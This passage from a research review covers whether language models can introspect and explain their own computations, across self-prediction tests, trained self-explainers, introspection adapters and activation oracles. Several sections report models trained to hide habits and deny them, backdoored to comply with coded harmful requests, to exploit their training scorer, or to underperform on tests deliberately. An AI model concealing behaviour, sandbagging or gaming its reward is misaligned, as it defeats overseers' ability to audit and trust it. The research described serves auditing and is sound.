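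This study has the best control for similarity, but its questions were about English rather than about the model. A model asked which sentence is better can apply a rule of grammar without using its own probabilities, and a good answer may differ from those probabilities. When asked, models with at least 70 billion weights chose the grammatical sentence more often than they assigned it the higher probability. The result is good evidence that linguists can't use a model's grammar judgements to measure its probabilities, but weaker evidence about what a model can report when asked about itself.

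In their temperature experiment, Song and colleagues asked models about themselves. The models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Three of the four models reported a high temperature more often after writing about an imaginary creature. The comparison with observers used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above, where the difference should have been easiest to see.

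A model could in principle have an advantage over an outside observer in estimating its temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a model gives one word 90% and another 10%, it writes the less likely word 25% of the time at a temperature of 2, but only about 1% of the time at 0.5. In a sentence with 20 such choices, it would write the less likely word about five times at the higher temperature, but only about once every four sentences at the lower one. A model that could recall how unlikely it had found each word would have good evidence of its temperature. The models apparently judged the style of the sentence instead. Comșa and Shanahan, whose examples inspired the test, had said they were not trying to measure how accurately a model can estimate its temperature.

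### An advantage without training

*Introspect-Bench* is a set of tests that asks models about their own behaviour without fine-tuning them first. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built it from four tasks:

- predicting a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the model's own response;
- predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning at length;
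- identifying which of five similar questions led to a given response;
- writing ten indirect clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of the model must then guess.

The models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and several versions of Gemini, generally scored higher on questions about themselves than other models did on questions about them (p = 0.021). The clue-writing task does little to distinguish the models, since every model scored above 90% on it.

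The table compares this design with the two earlier ones.

| | Binder and colleagues | The grammar study by Song and colleagues | Naphade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the questions about the model itself? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the model train for the task? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the observer learn from the model's past behaviour? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the researchers adjust for similarity? | No | Yes | No |
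| Did the model have an advantage? | Yes | No | Yes |

The observer's lack of information about the other model is a serious weakness in *Introspect-Bench*. If a model has never seen how another behaves, its best guess may be what it would do itself. That guess will be wrong wherever the two models differ, but right when the model is predicting itself. Adding near-twins as observers, as in the grammar study, would show how much of the self-prediction advantage remains.

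The ethical dilemmas produced the most interesting result, because a model cannot simulate pages of reasoning in a single forward pass. Naphade and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's choices after reasoning with its immediate choices and with its predictions, and found that the predictions were much closer. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. For example, if a model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning, choosing A 50% of the time immediately gives a divergence of 0.19, while predicting 70% gives 0.03.

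Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their longer-term behaviour, but their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a simpler explanation. When they asked it for a prediction, its attention in one layer spread over more of the dilemma, which they suggest led to a more careful analysis. A model that analyses the dilemma more carefully may come closer to its reasoned choice without any knowledge of its own reasoning. A different model, prompted to analyse it as carefully, might do equally well.

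### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Predicting behaviour is an indirect test of whether a model can report its internal states. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted a more direct one from neurofeedback, in which people learn to control a signal from their own brain by watching it on a screen. The method has four steps:

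1. Run a set of sentences through the model and record its activations.
2. Measure how far each sentence's activations point in a chosen direction.
3. Label the sentences according to whether this value is high or low.
4. Show the model some labelled sentences in a prompt and ask it to label a new one.

For example, if the activations are (2, 1, −1) and the direction is (1, 0, 1), the value is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = 1. The model receives only the sentences and labels, not these numbers. The sentences described actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. Some directions separated ethical actions from unethical ones, and others were the ones along which the activations varied most.

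The models often labelled new sentences correctly and could shift their activations in a chosen direction when asked. Ji-An and colleagues found that models could monitor and control some directions much better than others, and called the easier ones a "metacognitive space". They took the results as evidence that models can monitor their internal states.

Singh and colleagues point out that a model might succeed just by reading the sentences. If the direction separates kindness from cruelty, for example, the model can notice that kind sentences get one label and cruel ones the other. So they shuffled the ethical labels before using them to find a direction. The new direction was just as real a feature of the activations, but it no longer matched any obvious meaning. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label, and Llama-3.1-70B and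 a small Qwen model gave similar results.

This failure alone doesn't settle the question, because a model might have access to some directions but not to arbitrary ones, as Ji-An and colleagues' own results suggest. In a second, more damaging control, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors that represent the words before any layer of the network has processed them. With the same number of examples, the classifier predicted the labels for the directions of greatest variation at least as well as the models did. The models' ability to shift their activations has a similar explanation, since a model that can write a kinder sentence will also change any activations that track kindness.

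In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the same method to test whether models can report which of two beliefs is stronger. For example, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris, while its prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer appeared across the model's layers, then divided each set of measurements into three groups. They gave the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to assign new cases to the right group.

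Singh and colleagues gave their classifiers only the starting vectors for two names, either "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome". The input left out the rest of the prompt, so nothing in it indicated a conflict.

| What makes the prediction | Llama 3 70B: known answer | Llama 3 70B: contradicting answer | Gemma 3 27B: known answer | Gemma 3 27B: contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
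| Classifier with "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier with "Paris" and "Rome" | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The classifiers were clearly better for Gemma and about equal or slightly better for Llama. Singh and colleagues suspect the classifiers relied on simple properties such as how common a name is, because models tend to retain facts about familiar things. The classifiers had one advantage, since they could learn from up to 450 examples instead of 30. The comparison shows that the task can be solved without access to the model's internal state, but not that the models solved it that way.

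Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also added the vector for the contradicting answer to the model's activations. The model then reported that this belief was stronger and the other weaker. They describe this as preliminary evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that a model might calculate its report from its representations of the two names. Adding the vector for "Rome" would change that calculation even if the model never examined its beliefs.

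An observer with a copy of the model could always recompute its activations from the text, so no test of this kind can use labels that are completely independent of the input. The useful comparison is therefore with a low-compute method that does not run the model, and in both of these tasks such a method did at least as well.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

We can also compare a model's explanation of its own answer with an outside observer's. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, which was that it carried the 1, does badly in this comparison. Someone who had never used the model could have guessed the same thing, because schools teach addition that way. Anthropic's researchers discovered the two parallel paths that Claude actually used by tracing them inside the network.

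Hints allow a similar test without looking inside the model. If a model's answer changes to match a hint, an observer who has seen its answers with and without the hint knows the cause and can check whether the model mentions it. The test also works on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Reasoning that reaches the hinted answer without mentioning the hint has left out a cause, even if every sentence in it is true. The explanations of medical answers that Afolabi and colleagues collected often had this fault.

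Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests are becoming less useful because hints mislead better models less often. That may be true in general, but the hints in Afolabi's study still misled three leading 2025 models in most cases.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

Mayne and colleagues propose a different test. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease. The observer, which is another model, sees that decision and predicts the decision for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

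gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 0.09 / 0.30 = 30% of the errors, so the gain is 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects including health, income and ethics. Each model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. Chain-of-thought also helped, which is compatible with the hint results because reasoning can reveal most of the factors behind an answer and still omit one that would make the answer look bad.

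They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Models explained | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models had an advantage in explaining themselves. Some could draw on their written reasoning, but the Gemma models wrote none and still had a small advantage. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is modest, because the other model's explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain. The outside explainers had not studied the models they were explaining, so similarity could again account for the difference. A model that weighs age heavily will tend to mention age in its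 explanations, even if it has not inspected its own decision.

About 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men. Gains were lowest for moral dilemmas like this one, at 6% on average, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

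### Which change would alter the answer?

A model might instead describe what would have changed its answer. For example, a doctor might ask what blood pressure would have led the model to call a patient low-risk. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on such questions. To know the right answers, they first had each model judge every possible case in a small, artificial set. One set had 1,600 houses that differed in floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model judged whether each cost more than $1.5 million.

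A good answer must be valid, meaning that the change alters the model's judgement in a new conversation. It should also be minimal, because a larger change than necessary reveals little about where the model's judgement switches. The researchers measured a change by dividing the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. Suppose a house has three bedrooms, two bathrooms, one floor and 2,000 square feet, and enlarging it to 4,500 square feet would be just enough to alter the judgement. If floor areas in the set have a range of 9,500 square feet, the distance is (2,500 / 9,500) / 4 ≈ 0.07. If the model instead names the largest house in the set, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, its answer is valid but far from minimal, with a distance of about 0.75.

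OpenAI's o3 gave this largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise a price above the limit. When asked for any change that would alter the judgement, the models usually gave valid answers, but only 2.9% were the smallest possible change. When they were asked for the smallest change, this rose to 14.9%, but many of the suggested changes were now too small to alter the judgement. For judgements about people's income, the share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) had earlier also found that models' judgements often disagreed with the changes they proposed.

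Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Reasoning models such as o3 could compare distances almost perfectly. Unstable judgements were not the main problem either, because when the researchers worded the income question for Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways, 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording.

The models may not have been trying to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning about house prices, none addressed what the model itself would judge, and the reasoning often read as if another model were making the decision. But telling it to predict its own judgement step by step raised the share of valid answers only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

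A model's explanations can help an observer predict its judgements even though models are bad at identifying the exact value at which a judgement changes, because the two tasks require different knowledge. Reading that "blood pressure counted heavily" helps someone guess how the model will judge a patient with lower pressure, but not whether the judgement changes at 125 or 110. An outsider can find that number by trying each value in turn, and for questions of this kind a few runs of the model are more reliable than its own account.

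### Habits that a model can describe

Models have been better at describing habits they learned from fine-tuning. Besides the models that learned to take risks, Betley and colleagues trained some to write code with security flaws. According to the grammar study by Song and colleagues, these models could then state "The code I write is insecure".

Song and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text may already have linked unsafe code with descriptions of it. Learning to write unsafe code could then make the model more likely to produce those descriptions, without examining its own behaviour. This explanation is less plausible for the invented preferences in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, because no earlier text could have linked Gregor Samsa with particular tastes in washing machines.

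Naphade and colleagues also tested a habit with no natural description. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words, then asked it what its first or second word would be. It became better at predicting these words even though its training had never included questions about them. However, the model could choose only from the 50 words used in training. Seeing a familiar question may also have triggered the word it had learned to write, which would be the correct prediction.

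Here too, researchers could compare the fine-tuned model with an observer, by asking another model to read the same fine-tuning examples and describe the habit that training on them would produce. If the observer did as well as the fine-tuned model, the description could have come from the examples alone. The fine-tuned model would have a clearer claim to self-knowledge if it could also report effects of the training that the observer failed to predict. Guo, Ruis and colleagues report a related effect in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, and the trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than that of the models they had learned to explain.

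## Training a model to describe its own computations

Researchers can also try to train a model to explain itself better. They measure something about the model with an outside tool, write the result as a sentence, and fine-tune the model to give that sentence when asked. Then they test it on questions left out of the training. In the acid-reflux case, they would run the model on many patients with and without a user's suggestion, record which diagnoses changed, and train the model to state the result. This is the kind of outside supervision that Fields and colleagues thought a self-model would need. If it works, a user could learn from a conversation what would otherwise take an expert with special tools to find out.

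### Three kinds of question

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this with three kinds of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The lead author is the same Belinda Li mentioned in the acid-reflux example.

- **What does a feature encode?** A feature from a sparse autoencoder is a direction in the residual stream. If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database, where a language model had written them after seeing texts that activate each feature.
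- **What happens when activations are patched?** The model reads "Paris is the capital of" with a list of possible answers. The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, and to what.
- **Which inputs matter?** The model answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", then answers it again without the hint. The trained model has to predict how removing the hint would change the answer.

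In each case, one model, the explainer, learns to answer questions about another, the target. When a model explains itself, the explainer is a copy of the target, and the researchers train only the copy. For the first two questions, they insert the relevant vector into the explainer's input where a word's vector would normally go. This makes the explainer a kind of activation verbalizer, a language model trained to put activations into words.

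The table shows how often the explainer's answer was exactly right for patching and hints. The two models are Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each also served as the outside explainer for the other.

| Task | Target | Copy of the target, trained | Other model, trained | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Patching | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
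| Removing a hint | Qwen | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removing a hint | Llama | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Before training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it did change the answer for 67% of the test questions. Training on about 12,600 questions corrected most of that error. The trained copy also beat the other model every time, by 7 to 25 percentage points.

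For the feature experiments, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 131,000 features in each layer. Li and colleagues held back 50 per layer for testing and compared several explainers. In the table, "similarity" measures how closely an explainer's activations match the target's on the same text. Another language model scored the feature descriptions against Neuronpedia's, out of 100. The last column tests whether explainers trained only on single features can also describe whole activations. Its scores are instead correlations, multiplied by 100, between where the description implies that the vector should be active and where it is.

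| Explainer | Similarity | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (earlier version) | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (assistant version) | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (much larger) | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |

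The copy's advantage was greatest when training examples were scarce. With 1,024 examples per layer, or 0.8% of the total, the copy scored about 54 points on new features, 71% of its final score, while Qwen scored about 25, or 35% of its own. The copy's score was close to what someone could achieve by looking up the most similar feature in the complete set. Needing fewer labels matters in practice because each one takes work to produce.

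### Does a model only read its own language?

Singh and colleagues object that this advantage follows from how neural networks are built. Every model learns its own arrangement of directions, so a vector that stands for cities in Llama may mean nothing in Qwen. Llama can use the vector immediately, while Qwen must first learn to translate it. On this view, the copy's better scores aren't evidence of a special process of looking inward.

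The results for features support the objection. An earlier version of Llama described the target's features as well as the target's own copy did, and scores on whole activations fell as the explaining model became less similar to the target. The larger Llama needs an extra step that converts the target's vectors to its own format. When this step started from random values, the larger model scored 63.9 on features and 12.6 on whole activations. When the step was first trained to line up the two models' activations, the scores rose to the 74.1 and 33.8 in the table. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the assistant version of Gemma scored 57.1 and a copy of the target scored 43.5. So a closely related model can explain the target better than the target explains itself, if it is better at explaining in general.

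These descriptions would not count as introspection in the sense used here anyway, because the researcher gives the explainer a vector as input. The explainer is more like a doctor reading a scan of their own brain than a person noticing a thought.

The objection is weaker for hints, where the explainer receives only text and has nothing to translate. Qwen may do better there because it can work out what it would answer without the hint, as Binder and colleagues suspected of their models. Something similar may explain much of the patching result. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen explainer without showing it the patched vector, it was still right 59.9% of the time, better than Llama did with the vector. The same held with the roles reversed. Most of the advantage therefore came from knowing how the target responds to such sentences, and reading its activations added only a few points.

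Someone who only wants accurate explanations has little reason to care whether the explainer introspects, since a correct description of a feature is just as useful from a similar model. If similarity is what counts, a developer can train a similar model as the explainer and leave the model that serves users unchanged. The source of the accuracy matters more when the questions differ from those in training. An explainer that has learned which phrases usually go with which vectors may describe an unfamiliar vector fluently but wrongly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports encouraging results on this point for copies of the target model. On the correlation scale, the copy's descriptions scored 45.1 for new features and 49.7 for whole activations, while Qwen's fell from 40.6 to 21.1. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models on several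 kinds of question about themselves and found that adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, improved generalization, but it leaves open what information the models use.

### Reporting how much each consideration counts

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents, then asked the models to state the preferences they had learned. Nobody could guess these preferences, because the weight of each attribute was drawn at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same design, with Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine.

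The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate which weights it was using, and asked it to report those weights in separate conversations. In a second round of training, they showed the model the correct weights for half the agents and tested it on the other half. The table gives the correlation between reported and real weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
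| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models failed, which shows that common sense didn't help. The trained models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both. Their final accuracy is close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. They asked the models to choose for 100 new agents, for example which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and to report the weights behind those choices. Training on correct reports raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more useful, because most of what people want to know about a model did not come from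 an experimenter, but it is less well controlled. Ordinary ideas about cereal probably influence both the model's choices and its reports, so part of the improvement could come from learning how to turn those ideas into numbers. Researchers could measure how much by training a second model on the same reports and having it estimate the first model's weights.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. While learning to choose like Macbeth, the model may have learned a fact about Macbeth's tastes, which it later recalls without examining how it chooses. Singh and colleagues, who call the study's finding the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, raise the same possibility. They add that an observer can also estimate the weights by sampling enough of the model's choices, which is how the experimenters knew them.

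### One add-on for many models

A company that fine-tunes a model may not know everything the model has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can attach to a model without changing the original ones. The researchers first made several hundred versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that made any of these versions describe its own habit. A second stage of training used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

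The adapter also worked on models unlike those in its training. AuditBench is a set of 56 models that were trained to have hidden habits, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to admit them. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of investigations. The next-best tool achieved 53%, and the best tool that works on a model's internals achieved 44%. The scoring is lenient, because an investigation counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong.

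In another test, an attacker had taught nine models to answer harmful requests written in code but behave normally in plain language. A program summarized the adapter's reports into a list of each model's five most likely habits, and in 57.8% of attempts the list included the willingness to comply with harmful requests. The code never appeared in the reports. A third test used a model with 52 habits that all served to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. The model reported having 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the goal behind them. The adapter is therefore better at identifying a model's habits than at explaining them.

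The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. When attached to the original Llama, it mostly described habits from its training set that Llama did not have. Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that deliberately underperform on tests. The adapter reported this behaviour in 33.0% of responses from those two and in 15.8% from models that did not do it, a d′ of only about 0.6. The mix of models used to train the adapter also affects its reports. When the researchers added many harmless models, correct reports of harmful habits fell from 40.5% to 25.6% on average.

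Still, the correct reports must draw on something in the model. The adapter is the same for every model, so it cannot by itself explain why one describes spelling errors and another fire risks. A much simpler addition, one fixed vector at a single layer of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, also multiplied the rate of correct reports by about 2.4. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have, and Barez and colleagues conclude the same from this and related work. But they don't claim that this is introspection in Binder's sense, and an adapter could elicit a stored description of a habit just as well as an inspection of it.

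### Training a model to notice steering

The adapter deals with lasting habits. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report on a temporary change, a vector added to their activations. Safety researchers often add such vectors to steer a model's behaviour during tests, assuming the model can't detect them. This is the same operation as Lindsey's concept injection.

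They fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The training included normal trials, random vectors that the model should ignore, and prompts that suggested a different concept from the injected one. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, and the weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven raised a false alarm on normal trials. Qwen also named the concept in 71.2% of trials. By contrast, the untrained models that Lederman and Mahowald studied mostly guessed "apple".

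The models learned a fairly specific skill. The researchers made vectors for the same concepts by other methods, scaled them to the same size, and measured their alignment with the training vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Gemma 2 9B detected 91% of vectors with an alignment of 0.86 but only 1% of those with 0.29. It had learned to recognize a family of directions and would miss most other kinds of tampering. Ferrara's fine-tuned copy of Qwen may have had the same limit. Singh and colleagues studied only models without such training because fine-tuning may install a detector for one task without revealing what the model could do before.

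Some evidence suggests that the training built on mechanisms Gemma already had. In the trained Gemma, the layers after the injection gradually turned different concept vectors towards one shared direction, which then triggered the report. Before this training, Gemma already transformed the vectors in a similarly regular way, but towards a direction that did not trigger a report.

Detecting the vector did not help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Gemma towards wrong answers to factual questions, the steering succeeded in 14.1% of trials before the training and 39.6% after it. The untrained models often produced gibberish under strong steering, which partly explains the gap. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen 2.5 32B, without any steering, complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23%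 after it.

### Explanations that go out of date

Those side effects are an extreme case of a problem that Belinda Li describes in her essay *Introspective Interpretability*. Training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, which may make the explanations it is learning false. Li lists three responses: update the labels continuously, update them occasionally, or keep the old ones and hope the behaviour doesn't change much. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* avoids the problem by keeping the target model fixed, so strictly speaking each trained copy describes the model as it was before training.

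Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it. The correct label is "my answer would change from A to B". If the model learns during training to ignore the hint, it will answer B both times, and the label becomes false. Guo and colleagues tested what happens to a model that keeps training on such outdated labels. They trained Qwen3-8B to reduce the sum of two quantities:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

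The second term penalizes the model for answering ordinary questions differently from before, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The model's behaviour still changed somewhat. Where its current behaviour differed from the old label, its explanation matched the current behaviour in 79% of cases for hinted questions, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals. With λ at zero, behaviour changed more, and the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one.

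Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many places in the model and recorded the effects on its answer and on its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ at zero. Some correlation is unavoidable because both prompts contain the same question, but the difference suggests that the explanation had come to depend on the processing that produces the answer. When they taught a model new behaviour alongside the explanations, its explanations changed to match. Outdated labels therefore seem manageable while the model's behaviour stays close to the labels, but they are a poor basis for explaining a model that has changed a great deal.

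### Questions that are too easy

Li's second difficulty is that a model can often infer the right explanation from the text alone. In "Paris is the capital of", the words "Paris" and "capital" obviously matter more than "the", so a model can give that explanation without using any information about itself. Li and colleagues balanced their patching examples to make such inferences less useful, for instance by including equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers. Yet leaving out the patched vector lowered Qwen's score by only about four percentage points, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that a model can read its activations.

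Tests with hints can be misleading because the cause of the model's answer is always in a predictable place. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method by Hase and Potts gained 35 percentage points on hinted questions but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses in ordinary conversations, using unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. For instance, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a line of code that picks a random number. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not set a maximum and minimum. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

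In each investigation, the investigator tries several such changes, and the model learns to predict which ones matter. Changes that had little effect make good trick questions because the investigator thought they were promising enough to test. Models trained on this material improved on new conversations and on hinted questions, which were not in the training. But when the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the results were mixed.

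### Labels from the tools that training should replace

The third difficulty is getting correct explanations to train on. This is straightforward for behaviour, because researchers can run the model again to get the answer, and an investigation of the kind Karvonen and colleagues use costs one or two dollars. But labels for internal states come from the external tools whose cost and limits made self-explanation attractive.

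Those labels are often poor. Li and colleagues checked by hand 100 descriptions that had scored zero, and blamed the explainer alone for only about 27 of them. In about 43 cases the Neuronpedia label was wrong or vague. For example, one label mentioned technical computing terms, but the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", and the trained explainer had correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts. A model can thus do better than its labels when their errors are scattered, because it learns what most of the labels have in common. It can't correct an error that the labelling tool makes consistently, and a test against the same tool's labels would mark that error as correct.

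A self-explainer needs few labels, which partly answers the problem, because researchers could make a few thousand carefully. But they can do this only for states they know how to produce or recognize. In *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods*, Africa (2026) doubts that anyone can generate enough realistic examples of deception or scheming to trust a trained explainer on them. He adds that an explainer made from the model it explains shares that model's representations and training data, so it doesn't give an auditor an independent check.

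## Using a copy of the model to read its activations

A copy of a model may still be good at putting the original's activations into words, because the two share representations. Researchers can record activations from the original and give them to the copy as input to describe. This method falls between self-report and an external tool. The copy is almost the same network as the original, but a researcher chooses the activations and supplies them, as Belinda Li and colleagues did with feature vectors for their trained self-explainers.

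### From repeating a word to answering questions

Two methods from 2024 needed no training. One, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), copies the residual stream at one token of a text into a run on a different prompt. That prompt might list a few words, each repeated after an arrow, and end with a question mark. When the copied vector replaces the one for the question mark, the model continues the pattern by writing the word that the vector stands for. Another prompt asked for a description of the vector copied from the last token of "Alexander the Great". The model wrote about Great Britain when the vector came from the earliest layers, about the Great Depression when it came from later ones, and about Alexander himself when it came from layers later still.

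Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, asked the model to repeat or summarise a message and put the vector where the message should have been. The difficulty is that a language model keeps talking. A vector that stands for Mount Everest might produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", although only the first two words came from the vector. They therefore scored each word by how much the vector raised its probability:

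relevance = P(word | prompt, earlier words, vector) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

If "Everest" has a probability of 60% with the vector and 1% without it, its relevance is 0.59. If "attraction" has a probability of 70% with the vector and 68% without it, because the earlier words already suggest it, its relevance is only 0.02. In a test on text-based games, the model chose correctly between two possible states of an object 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a probe trained on 100 examples.

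Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's *LatentQA* (2024) trained the copy to answer questions about activations. The training conversations began with an instruction to the model, for instance to act like a pirate. The researchers recorded activations from these conversations and paired them with questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", whose answers they knew from the instruction.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training to about a million examples. Some were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. Others asked the copy to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from, which needs no labels. They added each activation to the vector of a placeholder token in the copy's prompt, after scaling it to the same length:

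new vector = old vector + (length of old vector) × (activation / length of activation)

If the placeholder's vector is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 10) has a length of 10, so the formula shrinks it to (0, 5) and adds it to the placeholder's vector, giving (3, 9).

| Method | What goes into the copy | What the researchers train | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One vector, in a prompt that invites a repetition or description | Nothing, if both models are the same | A word or short description |
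| SelfIE | One vector, in place of a message | Nothing | A summary of the "message" |
| LatentQA | The vectors from one layer, and a question | The copy, on conversations with known instructions | An answer |
| Activation oracle | One or more vectors, and a question | The copy, on three kinds of task | An answer |

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from ordinary models, then tested them on versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal information. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. But an oracle answers even when it has little evidence, and it often guesses wrongly.

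Asking an oracle the same question several times helps identify which answers are reliable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed this filter. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence and found that agreement between samples worked best for free-text answers.

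Oracles can also be biased toward one answer, like the models that always answered "yes" about injected thoughts. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model was flattering its user, the oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "no" whatever the activations were. Its probabilities for "yes" and "no" still separated flattery from non-flattery well (AUROC 0.83).

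### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training on questions requires researchers to know what the activations contain, which they usually don't. An autoencoder avoids this problem because it is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code, so the input itself is the correct answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic whose code is ordinary English. It uses two copies of the model under study:

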